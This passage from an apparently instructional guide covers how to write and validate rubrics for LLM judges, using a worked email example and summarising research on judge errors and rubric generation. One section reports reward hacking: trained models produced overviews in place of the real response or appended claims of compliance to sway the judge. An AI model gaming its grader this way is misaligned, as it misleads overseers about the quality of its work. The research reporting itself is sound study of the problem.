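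### Breaking one requirement at a time

The analyst also needs to know whether the judge notices when a response breaks a requirement. This test starts from an email that passes all six:

> Dear Ms Okafor,
>
> The lift will be out of service from Monday 9 to Friday 13 March. We know this will make that week difficult for you.
>
> Will you need to leave the building on any of those days? Please reply to this email and tell us what you would need.
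>
> We can also help with shopping deliveries.
>
> Kind regards,
> The building manager

The analyst then makes six copies and breaks one requirement in each, changing as little as possible:

| Edit | Only verdict that should change |
|---|---|
| Give only the start date, "from Monday 9 March" | R1 |
| Lengthen the apology until the email has 130 words | R2 |
| Add an invented phone number | R3 |
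| Replace the sentence about a difficult week with "This is a small inconvenience" | R4 |
| Delete the question about leaving the building and the request after it | R5 |
| Delete the sentence about shopping | R6 |

If the expected verdict doesn't change, the judge has missed the fault or the wording is too loose. If a second verdict changes, the judge has made a mistake, two requirements overlap or the edit broke more than one requirement. For example, replacing the question about access with "You can stay at home, so you'll hardly notice" would break both R5 and R4.

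*From Structure to Validity* used the same method on a large scale. The researchers took 1,500 prompts with expert-written requirements, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench. For each prompt they prepared a response that met every requirement, revising it where necessary. They then made small edits, such as removing a required fact, leaving out a safety warning or adding forbidden content. After each edit they checked every requirement again and kept the edited response only if the intended verdicts had changed and no others had. This left 1,498 responses that broke one requirement, 1,482 that broke several on the same theme, and 1,409 that broke requirements on different themes.

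Two model judges had to identify exactly which requirements each response broke:

| Broken requirements | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26.8% | 33.9% |
| Several on one theme | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Several on different themes | 23.9% | 40.6% |

These results look worse than they are, because a single wrong verdict in the rubric counts as a failure. If a judge is right 85% of the time on each of eight requirements and its errors are independent, it will get all eight right only 27% of the time. The judges did slightly better, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points, when they could also see the broader theme each requirement belonged to.

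Even so, the analyst shouldn't assume that a judge will catch an obvious fault. It is best to run the six edited emails through the judge that will do the final grading, using the same instructions.

### Trying a good but unusual response

Edited responses can show that a judge detects a fault, but they are poor evidence that a requirement is necessary. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the question of which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. Suppose a requirement says to check the options in at least two separate steps. Editing a good answer to violate this requirement may remove all the reasoning and leave only "29", which is a worse answer and makes the requirement seem necessary. But an answer written from scratch could be just as good as the original with only one step, by pointing out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3.

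Their test therefore begins with the best possible response that breaks one requirement but meets all the others. A small edit then makes the response comply. If the edited version is no better, that requirement is unnecessary.

For R1, the analyst might write an email that says, "The lift will stop working on Monday 9 March and will be back on Saturday 14 March." A literal judge would fail it because 13 March is missing, although adding that date would tell Ms Okafor nothing new. R1 is too narrow and should become:

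> R1: The email makes clear that the first day of the outage is 9 March and the last day is 13 March. One date is not enough.

The same test supports R6. Even an excellent email without the offer of shopping gets better when somebody adds it.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can spot a bad requirement just by reading the rubric. They had a model add a plausible but harmful requirement to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models which version was better. When the two models compared the rubrics directly, they were right less than half the time in five of six tests. When they compared responses written to satisfy each version, their accuracy rose in all six, to between 65% and 91%.

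The two kinds of comparison work best together. Yang and colleagues used both to decide which requirements to add to a rubric. Using the finished rubrics, they identified the better response 79.2% of the time on nine sets of test questions, compared with 76.1% without the responses written from scratch and 77.3% without the edited ones.

### How model judges misapply sound requirements

A judge can give the wrong verdict even when the requirement is clear. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an output and a requirement, using human verdicts as the standard. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails. The best model scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding records. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final agreed verdicts, so the best models were about as reliable as a trained person.

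When the researchers read the models' explanations, they found two main kinds of mistake. In *partial satisfaction*, a judge accepts a response that meets only part of the requirement. In *requirement expansion*, it adds a condition that isn't there. Both could easily occur with the email:

| | Partial satisfaction | Requirement expansion |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Passes "from Monday 9 March" | Fails an email that leaves out the year |
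| R5 | Passes "Let us know if you have any questions" | Fails a question about access because it doesn't mention a ramp |
| R6 | Passes "We're here to help" | Fails "We can have your groceries brought up" because it lacks the word "shopping" |

Telling a judge to be stricter doesn't reliably fix its grading. On the coding records, a prompt that required explicit and complete satisfaction raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. A model can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when grading coding records, but accepted near-matches in research reports. It is safer to state the boundary in the requirement itself, as R1 does with "One date is not enough".

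Judges also do better when they consider one requirement at a time. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% with a separate request for each requirement and 70.4% with the whole list in one request. It was asked for reasons before the verdict in both cases. In another experiment, three judges scored the same responses. Their average scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they were given the whole list and not asked for reasons, and from 62% to 74% with separate requests and reasons. These are older models, but six requests about a short email cost very little. R2 doesn't need a model, because a script can count the words.

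A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. They conclude that wrong verdicts depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the requirement. But if overlap means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap by about 4% and 7% by chance. On that definition, the models shared three to four times as many errors as chance predicts, although most of their errors were different.

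Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that other judges repeated a judge's errors much more often where that judge was most confident. Three language models judged the items on which Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasons, had made 84 confident errors, mostly on quality ratings. Of the models' verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors. Many of Jev's errors may not really be errors, because most were on items where the human raters had disagreed. Still, combining several judges' verdicts never did significantly better than the most accurate single judge.

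Disagreement between two models is therefore a good way to choose which verdicts a person should check, but the person should also check some unanimous verdicts, because both models can be wrong. Repeated votes by one judge are less useful. Peng and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came within three to five votes, since more votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Requirements that every response passes or fails

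All four original emails pass R6 and fail R5, so neither requirement helps rank them. Researchers disagree about whether to keep such requirements.

Malaquias Jr. et al. had three judges grade 16 models on their benchmark and discarded requirements that every model passed or every model failed. They also discarded those with unstable verdicts and those that the two best models failed but the worst passed. These filters removed 4,512 of 12,920 requirements (34.9%). The average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking grew by 47%, and the judges, who had disagreed about two of the 16 places, now agreed on all of them. *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, similarly instructs a model to delete "generic filler with no discriminativeness".

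The wider gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Removing a requirement that all the models pass or all of them fail leaves the differences in points unchanged but lowers the maximum score, so every gap grows as a percentage. If all the discarded requirements had been like this, the gaps would have grown by 54% without any improvement in the ranking. The better agreement between the judges is a small but real gain.

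For the email, removing R5 and R6 under the original weights would leave the order unchanged but raise D's score from 70% to 92%. The higher score would be harmless in a ranking of models, but it would seriously mislead the manager, who wants to know whether the email is fit to send, because D still doesn't address how Ms Okafor will leave the building.

The argument for keeping such requirements is that the task demands them. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, rates the indispensable elements of an answer as most important and those that merely improve it as less important. By that standard, R5 is indispensable no matter how many models fail it. R6 should stay too, because four passes are weak evidence that models always include the offer. If a fifth of responses left it out, all four emails would still include it 41% of the time.

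An experiment in *From Structure to Validity* shows that choosing requirements by how well they separate responses can select ones that are invalid for the task. The researchers tested possible requirements on six responses of varying quality and favoured those that gave the responses different scores and on which two judges agreed. Of the requirements they selected this way, 17.8% were invalid. Checking validity first removed all of these and kept about half of the improvement in separating responses. When the researchers left the validity check out of their full method, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, in one case from 64.3% to 50.4%.

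An analyst should therefore first keep only the requirements that the task demands, and then choose among them by how well they separate the responses. If every response fails a requirement, the analyst should check whether it rests on a wrong fact or demands something the prompt makes impossible. R5 can stay, because the sample email above passes it without inventing anything. A requirement like "The email is in English" can go, because every model will pass it and nobody doubted that they would.

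During training, a requirement does not affect which of the sampled responses the model learns to prefer if they all get the same verdict on it. R6 is still worth keeping because it would start to matter as soon as the model began to leave out the offer.

### Regrading and keeping versions

A change that fixes one verdict can spoil another, so the analyst should regrade every earlier response after each revision. Version 1 is the rubric at the start of these tests, and version 2 includes the changes to R1, R3 and R4:

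| Response | Version 1 (of 20) | Version 2 (of 22) | Mandatory requirements failed in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 13 | R3, R5 |
| B | 13 | 15 | R5 |
| C | 10 | 12 | R1, R5 |
| D | 14 | 14 | R5 |
| E, with the stairlift | 20 | 18 | R3 |
| The sample email | 20 | 22 | None |
| The email with 14 March | 15 | 22 | None |

The revision worked as the analyst intended. B now ranks above D, version 2 rules out E, and the email with the unusual dates gets full marks. C still fails R1, so R1 still catches the fault it was meant to catch, despite the looser wording.

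Each saved version should include the exact wording and weights, the reason for every change and the response that prompted it. Scores from different versions aren't comparable. Comparing D's old score of 70% with B's new score of 68% would put D first, even though version 2 ranks B higher. For the same reason, Malaquias Jr. et al. freeze their requirements after filtering, so that later models are scored on the same list. That makes comparisons fair, but a new kind of failure can go unpenalised until somebody releases a new version.

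Grading can change even if the text doesn't, for example when a developer updates the judge. Shan and Shao propose periodically rescoring a fixed set of responses and measuring the new scores' correlation with the original ones. A large drop in correlation would prompt a revision or a check by people. They note that nobody has validated this method. With only seven emails, the analyst can look for verdicts that have changed. People should also repeat some of their own grading, because criteria drift can alter their standards.

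### Deciding when to stop

Yang and colleagues revise each rubric for at most ten rounds, stopping early if five rounds in a row bring no change. In their experiments, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off while the rubrics and the cost kept growing, so a rubric's growth does not show that it is improving.

Five rounds without a change would be excessive for a person working on one email. A reasonable rule is to stop after one full unchanged round, if it includes a response from a model whose responses the analyst hasn't read before, a good but unusual response and a set of edited responses. The email rubric hasn't reached that point. The two readers haven't used the new wording of R1 and R3 or the examples in R4, so the analyst doesn't know whether people apply them the same way.

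## What reading the responses adds and what it misses

Only two of the six requirements for the email, R3 on invented details and R4 on belittling the outage, depended on reading the responses. The email is a single made-up example, so it can't show how typical that proportion is. Several studies provide better evidence, and their results seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. A list that separates a better response from a worse one may still differ from what an expert would ask for, and it may train a model badly.

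### What people add after reading

Szymanski and colleagues compared people's criteria before and after they read models' answers. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had previously sought help with their diet or their studies. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. Each participant then read answers by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and revised their criteria or added new ones. Everyone did this for three prompts, spending about 10 minutes on the first stage and 15 on the second. Five language models went through the same two stages.

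Reading the answers led the dietitians to add new kinds of criteria as well as refine their first lists. They wrote 22.4 criteria on average before seeing any answers, and wrote or revised 25.6 afterwards. A quarter of the later criteria concerned justification, clarity or layout, which none of the first ones covered. Participants in the EvalGen study typically added only one or two criteria of their own, but they had a tool that suggested criteria, whereas the interviewers in the dietitians' study asked everyone to refine or add to their lists.

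Many of the additions were reactions to errors and gaps in the answers. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered unsuitable, so she added that a response should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Another dietitian objected to "likely high", a phrase that probably no one would think to ban before seeing a model use it, and required "high" whenever a food's added sugar exceeds 20% of the recommended daily value.

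The criteria that language models wrote mostly described what the answers already contained, and sometimes required the opposite of what the experts wanted. One prompt asked for a hint for a pupil who had solved part of an equation. After reading the answers, a teacher required the response to stop after one step, because the pupil doesn't need the others yet. A model given the same answers wrote a criterion requiring a breakdown of the next steps. A judge using that criterion would fail the hint the teacher wanted.

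The models were from 2024 and had deliberately minimal instructions, so current models may do better. The experiment had no group that spent the second 15 minutes thinking without answers to read, so people might have thought of some of the additions anyway. The researchers also didn't test whether the later criteria improved grading.

### What readers take over from the responses

After reading the answers, all three groups also wrote criteria about features the answers already had. One answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required responses to say right away whether a food is an ideal choice. That may well be a good requirement, but the dietitian adopted it because one model happened to write that way, and a different set of answers might have led to a different requirement.

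Reading the answers may also have drawn the dietitians' attention away from what the answers lacked. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions before reading, and 0.6 afterwards. Part of the drop is natural, since they had no need to write the same criterion twice, but Szymanski and colleagues suggest that seeing concrete outputs also narrowed people's focus. They ask how much of criteria drift is overfitting, where people fit their standards to the particular answers they read. If several people read the same three answers, their standards will tend to shift in the same direction, so their agreement afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems.

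*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* contains more extreme examples, from a method that repeatedly refines a model's requirements against sample responses. One prompt was for an email selling a website-speed service, as short as possible and focused on revenue. The first list had seven requirements, including a limit of 100 words. The final list had 30, which no short email could meet in full. They included an analogy, industry case studies, specific dollar amounts and an outline of how the service works. The word limit was gone, and only one item still required brevity.

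Another prompt asked how Greek thought influenced science. The first list included a warning against attributing modern ideas such as peer review to the Greeks, but the final list required the response to identify the impact of Greek dialectic on peer review. It also required the metaphor of a "cathedral of knowledge", which almost certainly came from one of the samples. The paper warns that too much splitting can produce requirements that follow the samples' quirks. Yet this method did better than any other in the paper at telling good responses from bad ones.

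### Telling a better response from a worse one

The researchers used two collections of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. From JudgeBench, which has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, they used 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o. PPE has about 10,000 pairs that people compared in an online chat service. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the pairs. To write the response-derived rubrics, it read the prompt and eight sample responses, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

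| Percentage of pairs judged correctly | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric from the prompt and eight responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| The same after splitting and filtering | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Sample responses improved the rubric in all four columns, by 9 to 24 percentage points. However, a rubric written in one pass with the samples was better than no rubric in only one column, so most of the improvement offset the harm done by a poor rubric.

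The prompt-derived rubrics did worse than chance on JudgeBench. Ties may partly explain this, because the judge prefers a response only if its score is strictly higher. Another likely reason is that the instructions for writing rubrics forbade requirements that answer the question. A writer who sees only a hard question and isn't allowed to answer it will tend to write requirements such as "correctly considers the legal elements", which leave the judge to work out what is correct.

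Sample responses supply some of the missing knowledge. For a question about a claim of malicious prosecution, the refined list named the four elements of the claim and the exception that allows character evidence when character is directly at issue, which comes close to stating an answer. Some of the improvement on JudgeBench therefore probably comes from facts and arguments in the samples rather than from faults the model noticed in them.

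### How splitting and filtering works

The method behind the last row of the table has four steps:

1. A model reads the prompt and the eight samples and writes a first list, with about seven requirements on average.
2. A judge checks each requirement against every sample. If more than two samples pass, the model proposes two narrower requirements.
3. A filter discards any proposal that overlaps with an existing requirement or contradicts it. It also discards proposals that favour a response by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one by GPT-4o.
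4. The process repeats until the filter has rejected 15 proposals. By then the list has about 20 requirements.

The final weights give less influence to requirements whose verdicts tend to go together, so that the same quality doesn't count several times.

The mathematical argument for the method is a limit on how often the weighted sum can pick the wrong response. In the simplest case, m requirements have equal weights, each favours the better response slightly more often than not, and any two have errors with correlation ρ. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most

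exp(−c · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

where c is larger if each requirement is more informative and less noisy. The fraction is the effective number of independent observations, the same formula that applies to correlated models. If ρ is 0.3, seven requirements are worth 2.5 independent ones and twenty are worth only 3.0. If ρ is 0.1, the increase is from 4.4 to 6.9. Splitting a requirement therefore helps little if the pieces mostly repeat each other, and it does harm if a piece favours the worse response.

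The filter that compares a weak model with a strong one is a crude way to catch harmful pieces. The researchers recommend turning it off where people might reasonably prefer the weaker model's answer, for example because it is more cautious. With equal weights, GPT-4o judged 70.0% of the JudgeBench pairs correctly, and adjusting the weights raised this to 73.3%.

The choice of sample responses mattered more:

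| Models that wrote the samples | Percentage of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3 |

GPT-4o wrote the rubrics in all four cases, and reading its own responses helped much less than reading Gemini's. This supports the advice to read responses by models from several developers. Adding a weak model's responses to GPT-4o's lowered the result by two points, or seven pairs out of 350, which could easily be chance. The weak responses at least didn't help here, where the task was to separate two answers by a strong model.

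### When a checklist helps a judge

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found much less harm from checklists written without seeing the responses. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, varying their length and detail, and eight judge models used them to compare 885 pairs of responses. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist.

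The most likely reason the results differ is how the judges used the lists. In this experiment, a judge answered each item and then gave an overall verdict, so it could consider things the list left out. In the experiment with JudgeBench and PPE, the weighted sum decided the verdict, and the judge was instructed to consider nothing outside the requirement. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best training results from a judge that read the rubric and then gave one overall rating. In addition, the 885 pairs mostly test whether a response follows its instructions, and a writer can largely tell from the prompt what to check for.

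Furuhashi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out when a checklist is worth using. Each judge first evaluated every case ten times without one, and the researchers applied the checklist only where the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. When the judges compared pairs of responses, this selective use brought a significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. It brought no significant improvement when they scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5. No single way of writing the checklist was best for every judge.

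But the human scores in the second task are a weak standard. Three experts scored each response, and their scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones. The researchers also inspected checklist items that had moved a judge's verdicts further from the human ones, and considered more than 85% of those items usable. A sensible requirement can lower a judge's agreement with people who don't apply it consistently. Because every checklist in this study came from the prompt alone, the results don't show whether reading responses would have helped.

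### Matching what experts ask for

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) make the strongest case against deriving requirements from responses. They argue that this biases a rubric towards the candidate responses, "potentially overlooking task requirements that all candidates satisfy or violate". The email rubric has an example of each, since all four emails offered help with shopping and none dealt with access.

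Liu and Wang's own system, ReVeR, has a small model reason about the prompt alone. The model identifies what the user wants to receive, the explicit requirements, what a competent reader would also expect, and how a response could fail while seeming relevant. It then writes hard rules and principles. To test ReVeR, Liu and Wang compared its rubrics with the experts' rubrics in RubricBench. *Precision* is the share of generated requirements that match an expert's, and *recall* is the share of the experts' requirements that the generated ones cover.

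| | Chat prompts: precision | Chat prompts: recall | Instruction-following prompts: precision | Instruction-following prompts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR | 37.5% | 31.1% | 48.3% | 47.2% |
| Rubric-ARM | 24.2% | 25.3% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Rubric-RM | 20.3% | 28.9% | 26.4% | 43.8% |

The two rival systems learned to write rubrics from contrasts between better and worse responses. ReVeR matched the experts more closely on every measure, but the results only partly support the criticism that requirements derived from responses miss what all the responses share. Such omissions should mainly lower recall, yet ReVeR's recall was only 2.2 and 3.4 points higher than Rubric-RM's. Its precision was 17 and 22 points higher, because the rivals' main fault was adding requirements that the experts hadn't asked for.

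Some of those additions may have been good. The experts had seen no responses, so a requirement that people would think of only after reading them counts as a mismatch. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the requirements came from. The rival systems, too, see only the prompt when they write a rubric, and they use larger models. Responses also influenced ReVeR, because its training kept only the 30,310 of 41,388 examples in which the rubric led a judge to the preferred response.

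A second experiment gives clearer evidence because it compares one system before and after further training. Liu and Wang rewarded ReVeR's rubric writer whenever its rubric led the judge to score the better of two responses higher. Average accuracy at picking the better response rose from 68.1% to 69.1% across eleven tests. But agreement with the experts, measured by a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction-following prompts. The new rubrics dropped explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities, such as accuracy.

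The reward explains this change. If both responses are in Spanish, a rule about Spanish doesn't separate them, and the rubric writer gets no reward for a tie. A quality scored from 0 to 100 almost always separates two responses. A rubric writer that learns only from differences will therefore tend to neglect requirements that most responses meet, even though breaking one would make a response unacceptable.

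### Training a model on the requirements

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of list by their quality and then by their effect on training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one kind from the prompt alone. For the other, it was also given responses from four smaller Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and had to list all the ways a response could fail. The researchers assessed the lists for 50 prompts by hand, and GPT-4o assessed those for 500.

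| | By hand: prompt alone | By hand: with responses | GPT-4o: prompt alone | GPT-4o: with responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the prompt | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Preferred overall (% of prompts) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The lists written with responses scored better in both assessments, but for different reasons. In the manual assessment, their clearest advantage was that each item tested one thing. GPT-4o rated almost every item in both kinds of list as testing one thing, so it probably missed many compound items. The two assessments also gave opposite results on which lists were more comprehensive. The 50 prompts came from the easier part of the collection, so this difference could be due to the prompts or to the assessor. In both assessments,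 the response-derived items were rated slightly less likely to follow from the prompt, which is consistent with a small bias towards the sample responses.

For the training experiment, the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prompts from real conversations. The large model scored both responses on every checklist item, and a program helped score the items that code can check. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

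| Test | Before this training | Checklists from the prompt alone | Checklists with responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions followed, strict | 72.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, all instructions followed, loose | 75.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench, share of requirements met | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

All three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, but the value of reading responses varied. Reading them made no difference on InFoBench, while on IFEval the checklists derived from prompts left the model slightly worse than before. The loose version of IFEval does not penalise small faults of presentation, such as an unwanted opening line.

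The weak responses were useful here, unlike in the JudgeBench experiment. This makes sense because the aim was to improve a model with 7 billion parameters, and responses by models of that size or smaller show the mistakes it is likely to make. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o had to choose between two strong answers, and the gross errors found in weak responses are little help with that.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that a method can be better at ranking responses but worse for training. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Skywork, a model trained to give each response a single score, picked the better response 89.9% of the time, against 80.7% for checklists. But training on Skywork's scores lowered the strict IFEval result from 72.5 to 68.0 and the FollowBench result from 71.4 to 69.5. Training with Skywork did give better results than checklists on AlpacaEval, which compares general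 answers, so the advantage of checklists is greatest for following instructions. The checklists in the ranking test were written without responses, while those used for training were derived from responses.

### How models exploited the gaps

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can satisfy many requirements. For example, "This email will give the dates, 9 to 13 March, and offer help with shopping" might pass R1 and R6, although nobody could send it to Ms Okafor.

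The researchers added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and must suit the context. This is a poor requirement by the usual standards, since it combines two demands and doesn't define "excessive". But it covers something that analysts easily omit, whether they write the list from the prompt alone or after reading responses. When the task is to write an email, for example, an analyst who reads only the prompt assumes that the response will be an email, and one who reads four emails has no reason to question that assumption.

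Liu and Wang report a different exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several systems as the source of reward. After one of the training runs with Rubric-ARM, 133 of the model's 541 IFEval responses ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training. Of these, 56 included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, up from 1.

The claims often made the responses break the instructions. Strict IFEval accuracy fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Loose accuracy, which also checks the response without its first or last line, was 12 points higher than strict accuracy, so many answers failed only because of text the model added before or after them. On another test, the model broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4%. For example, if an answer had to be entirely in lower case, a closing note in ordinary sentence case would break the rule.

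The training looked successful if judged only by general preference scores. The score on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers to difficult requests, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but the gain was only 2.5 points after correcting for style.

Response-derived requirements can't be the only cause, because training with Rubric-RM, which also learned from contrasts, produced just one explicit claim of compliance. The judge also matters, because Rubric-ARM's judge only reads the response, and a confident claim may influence it. ReVeR's judge can run a program to count words or letters, and models trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims.

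A third problem is that training with these rubrics can make a model less safe. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* trained two small models on 4,000 ordinary, non-toxic prompts. With rubrics written in one pass from the prompt and sample responses, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell from 70.1 to 61.0, and Qwen3 4B's from 75.9 to 71.1. Training with a judge that had no rubric left both scores almost unchanged. A plausible explanation is that responses to harmless prompts rarely differ in safety, so the rubrics didn't mention it and training gave the models no reason to preserve it. Reading responses doesn't always cause this loss. The split and filtered rubrics lowered neither score when their weights were equal or adjusted for correlation, but with weights chosen by a language model, Llama's score still fell to 67.1.

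### Writing both lists and merging them

An unacceptable email about the lift can pass either kind of list. The analyst could write R1, R2, R5 and R6 from the prompt, and the email with the invented stairlift passes all four. The criticisms of the first four emails produce R1 to R4. An email containing only "The lift will be out of service from Monday 9 to Friday 13 March" passes all of those, but it offers no help and leaves Ms Okafor to work out how to leave the building.

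None of the experiments supports ignoring the prompt, because they compared lists that models wrote from the prompt alone with lists they wrote from the prompt and responses together. Writing one list from both sources is also different from merging two lists written separately. For a person who plans to merge, the prompt-derived list has to come first, because after reading the responses they can't write the list they would have written without them.

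Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts first write criteria from the prompt, then look for errors and omissions in the outputs, preferably by annotating them slowly instead of giving quick ratings. They note that they haven't tested this workflow in practice. It does keep both the professional standards that the dietitians in their study wrote down at first and the reactions to particular mistakes that came later.

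When merging the lists, the analyst should combine requirements that test the same thing and keep the more specific wording, provided that good but different responses would still pass. Requirements drawn from the prompt stay even if all the responses pass or all of them fail. A requirement drawn from a response needs a stricter check, because it may describe one model's habit. The analyst can ask whether someone who had never seen that response would find fault with another response for not meeting the requirement. This check would remove most of the 30 items on the list for the short sales email.

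Two people can each read responses from a different set of models, then compare their lists of requirements. If both list the same requirement, it is less likely to reflect a quirk of one set of responses than if they had read the same set. If the rubric will be used to train a model, the merged list also needs an item that neither reader is likely to write, such as "The response is the email itself, ready to send, with no commentary before or after it."

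## Having language models derive the requirements

Developers who train models need rubrics for thousands of prompts, so they have automated much of this work. Their systems differ mainly in what they give the rubric-writing model. It may get a pair of responses with a known winner, a group of responses that all meet a requirement, or a bad response that gets full marks.

### Contrasting a better response with a worse one

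OpenRubrics starts from ranked responses. A model writes a rubric that lists the prompt's explicit demands and states, as general principles, what makes the higher-ranked responses better. The model then judges the same responses with the rubric, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only if the verdicts match the ranking. If there are more than two responses, they require at least half of the pairwise verdicts to match and drop the pairs whose verdicts don't.

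This filter removes many rubrics that favour the wrong response, but with a single pair, a rubric unrelated to either response would still pass about half the time by chance. For the science and medical prompts, two scoring models, rather than people, picked the best and worst responses, so those rubrics reflect the models' preferences.

Liu and colleagues used the rubrics to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to judge pairs of responses with it. Together, they averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for the same model without this training. The researchers credit the contrast and the filter for the gain, but this comparison can't show how much of it came simply from training on the task.

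*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, tested the value of the contrast more directly. Its system finds the differences between responses before it writes requirements. A model profiles each response on the qualities that matter for the prompt, and supports each assessment with a quotation from the prompt and one from the response. If the prompt forbids Python code, for example, the profile quotes both the ban and the code that breaks it. A model then reads both profiles and writes a short rubric that explains why one response was preferred. The researchers filter the rubrics much as OpenRubrics does and train a smaller model to write similar ones.

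| What the judge used | RewardBench | RMBench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Rubrics learned from examples written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Rubrics learned from examples based on profiles | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

The one-step rubrics helped on RewardBench but hardly at all on the other two tests, while the rubrics based on profiles helped on all three. This is good evidence that it helps to quote the faulty passage before writing a requirement, as the analyst does by hand.

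The CDRRM writer also reads the two responses that the judge is about to compare, whereas the trained OpenRubrics writer sees only the prompt. A rubric tailored to one pair is useful for choosing between those two responses, but may be unfair to a third. In one example, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a complete paragraph. The other is longer, with headings and lists, and breaks off in the middle of a sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the longer response and called it comprehensive. CDRRM wrote two rules, and with them the judge chose correctly:

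- The summary must be complete and not cut off.
- It must not have headings or bullet points that nobody requested.

The first rule is sound. The second is too rigid, because many good executive summaries have headings. Imagining a good response written differently would have exposed this problem. Neither rule requires the description of the company to be true. Both responses describe it as a digital marketing agency with much the same services, so comparing them does little to show whether that description is accurate.

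Contrasts may also produce more requirements than a judge needs. CDRRM found that most rubrics in earlier collections had at least seven requirements. Deleting a few at random and retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. But the judge was already right 95.65% of the time, so the test was probably too easy to show which requirements mattered.

### Replacing requirements that every response passes

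As a model improves in training, more and more of its responses pass the same requirements, which then no longer affect what it learns. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replace such requirements during training. They trained a small model to write video scripts as follows:

1. The model writes eight scripts for one request, and a judge scores each script on every requirement.
2. A requirement becomes replaceable if all eight scripts get full marks on it.
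3. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and replaces up to three such requirements with new ones, based on differences that the rest of the rubric misses.
4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new requirements, and the model learns from the updated scores.

Requirements that all eight scripts fail stay in the rubric, because the model may still need to learn them. R5 would therefore stay.

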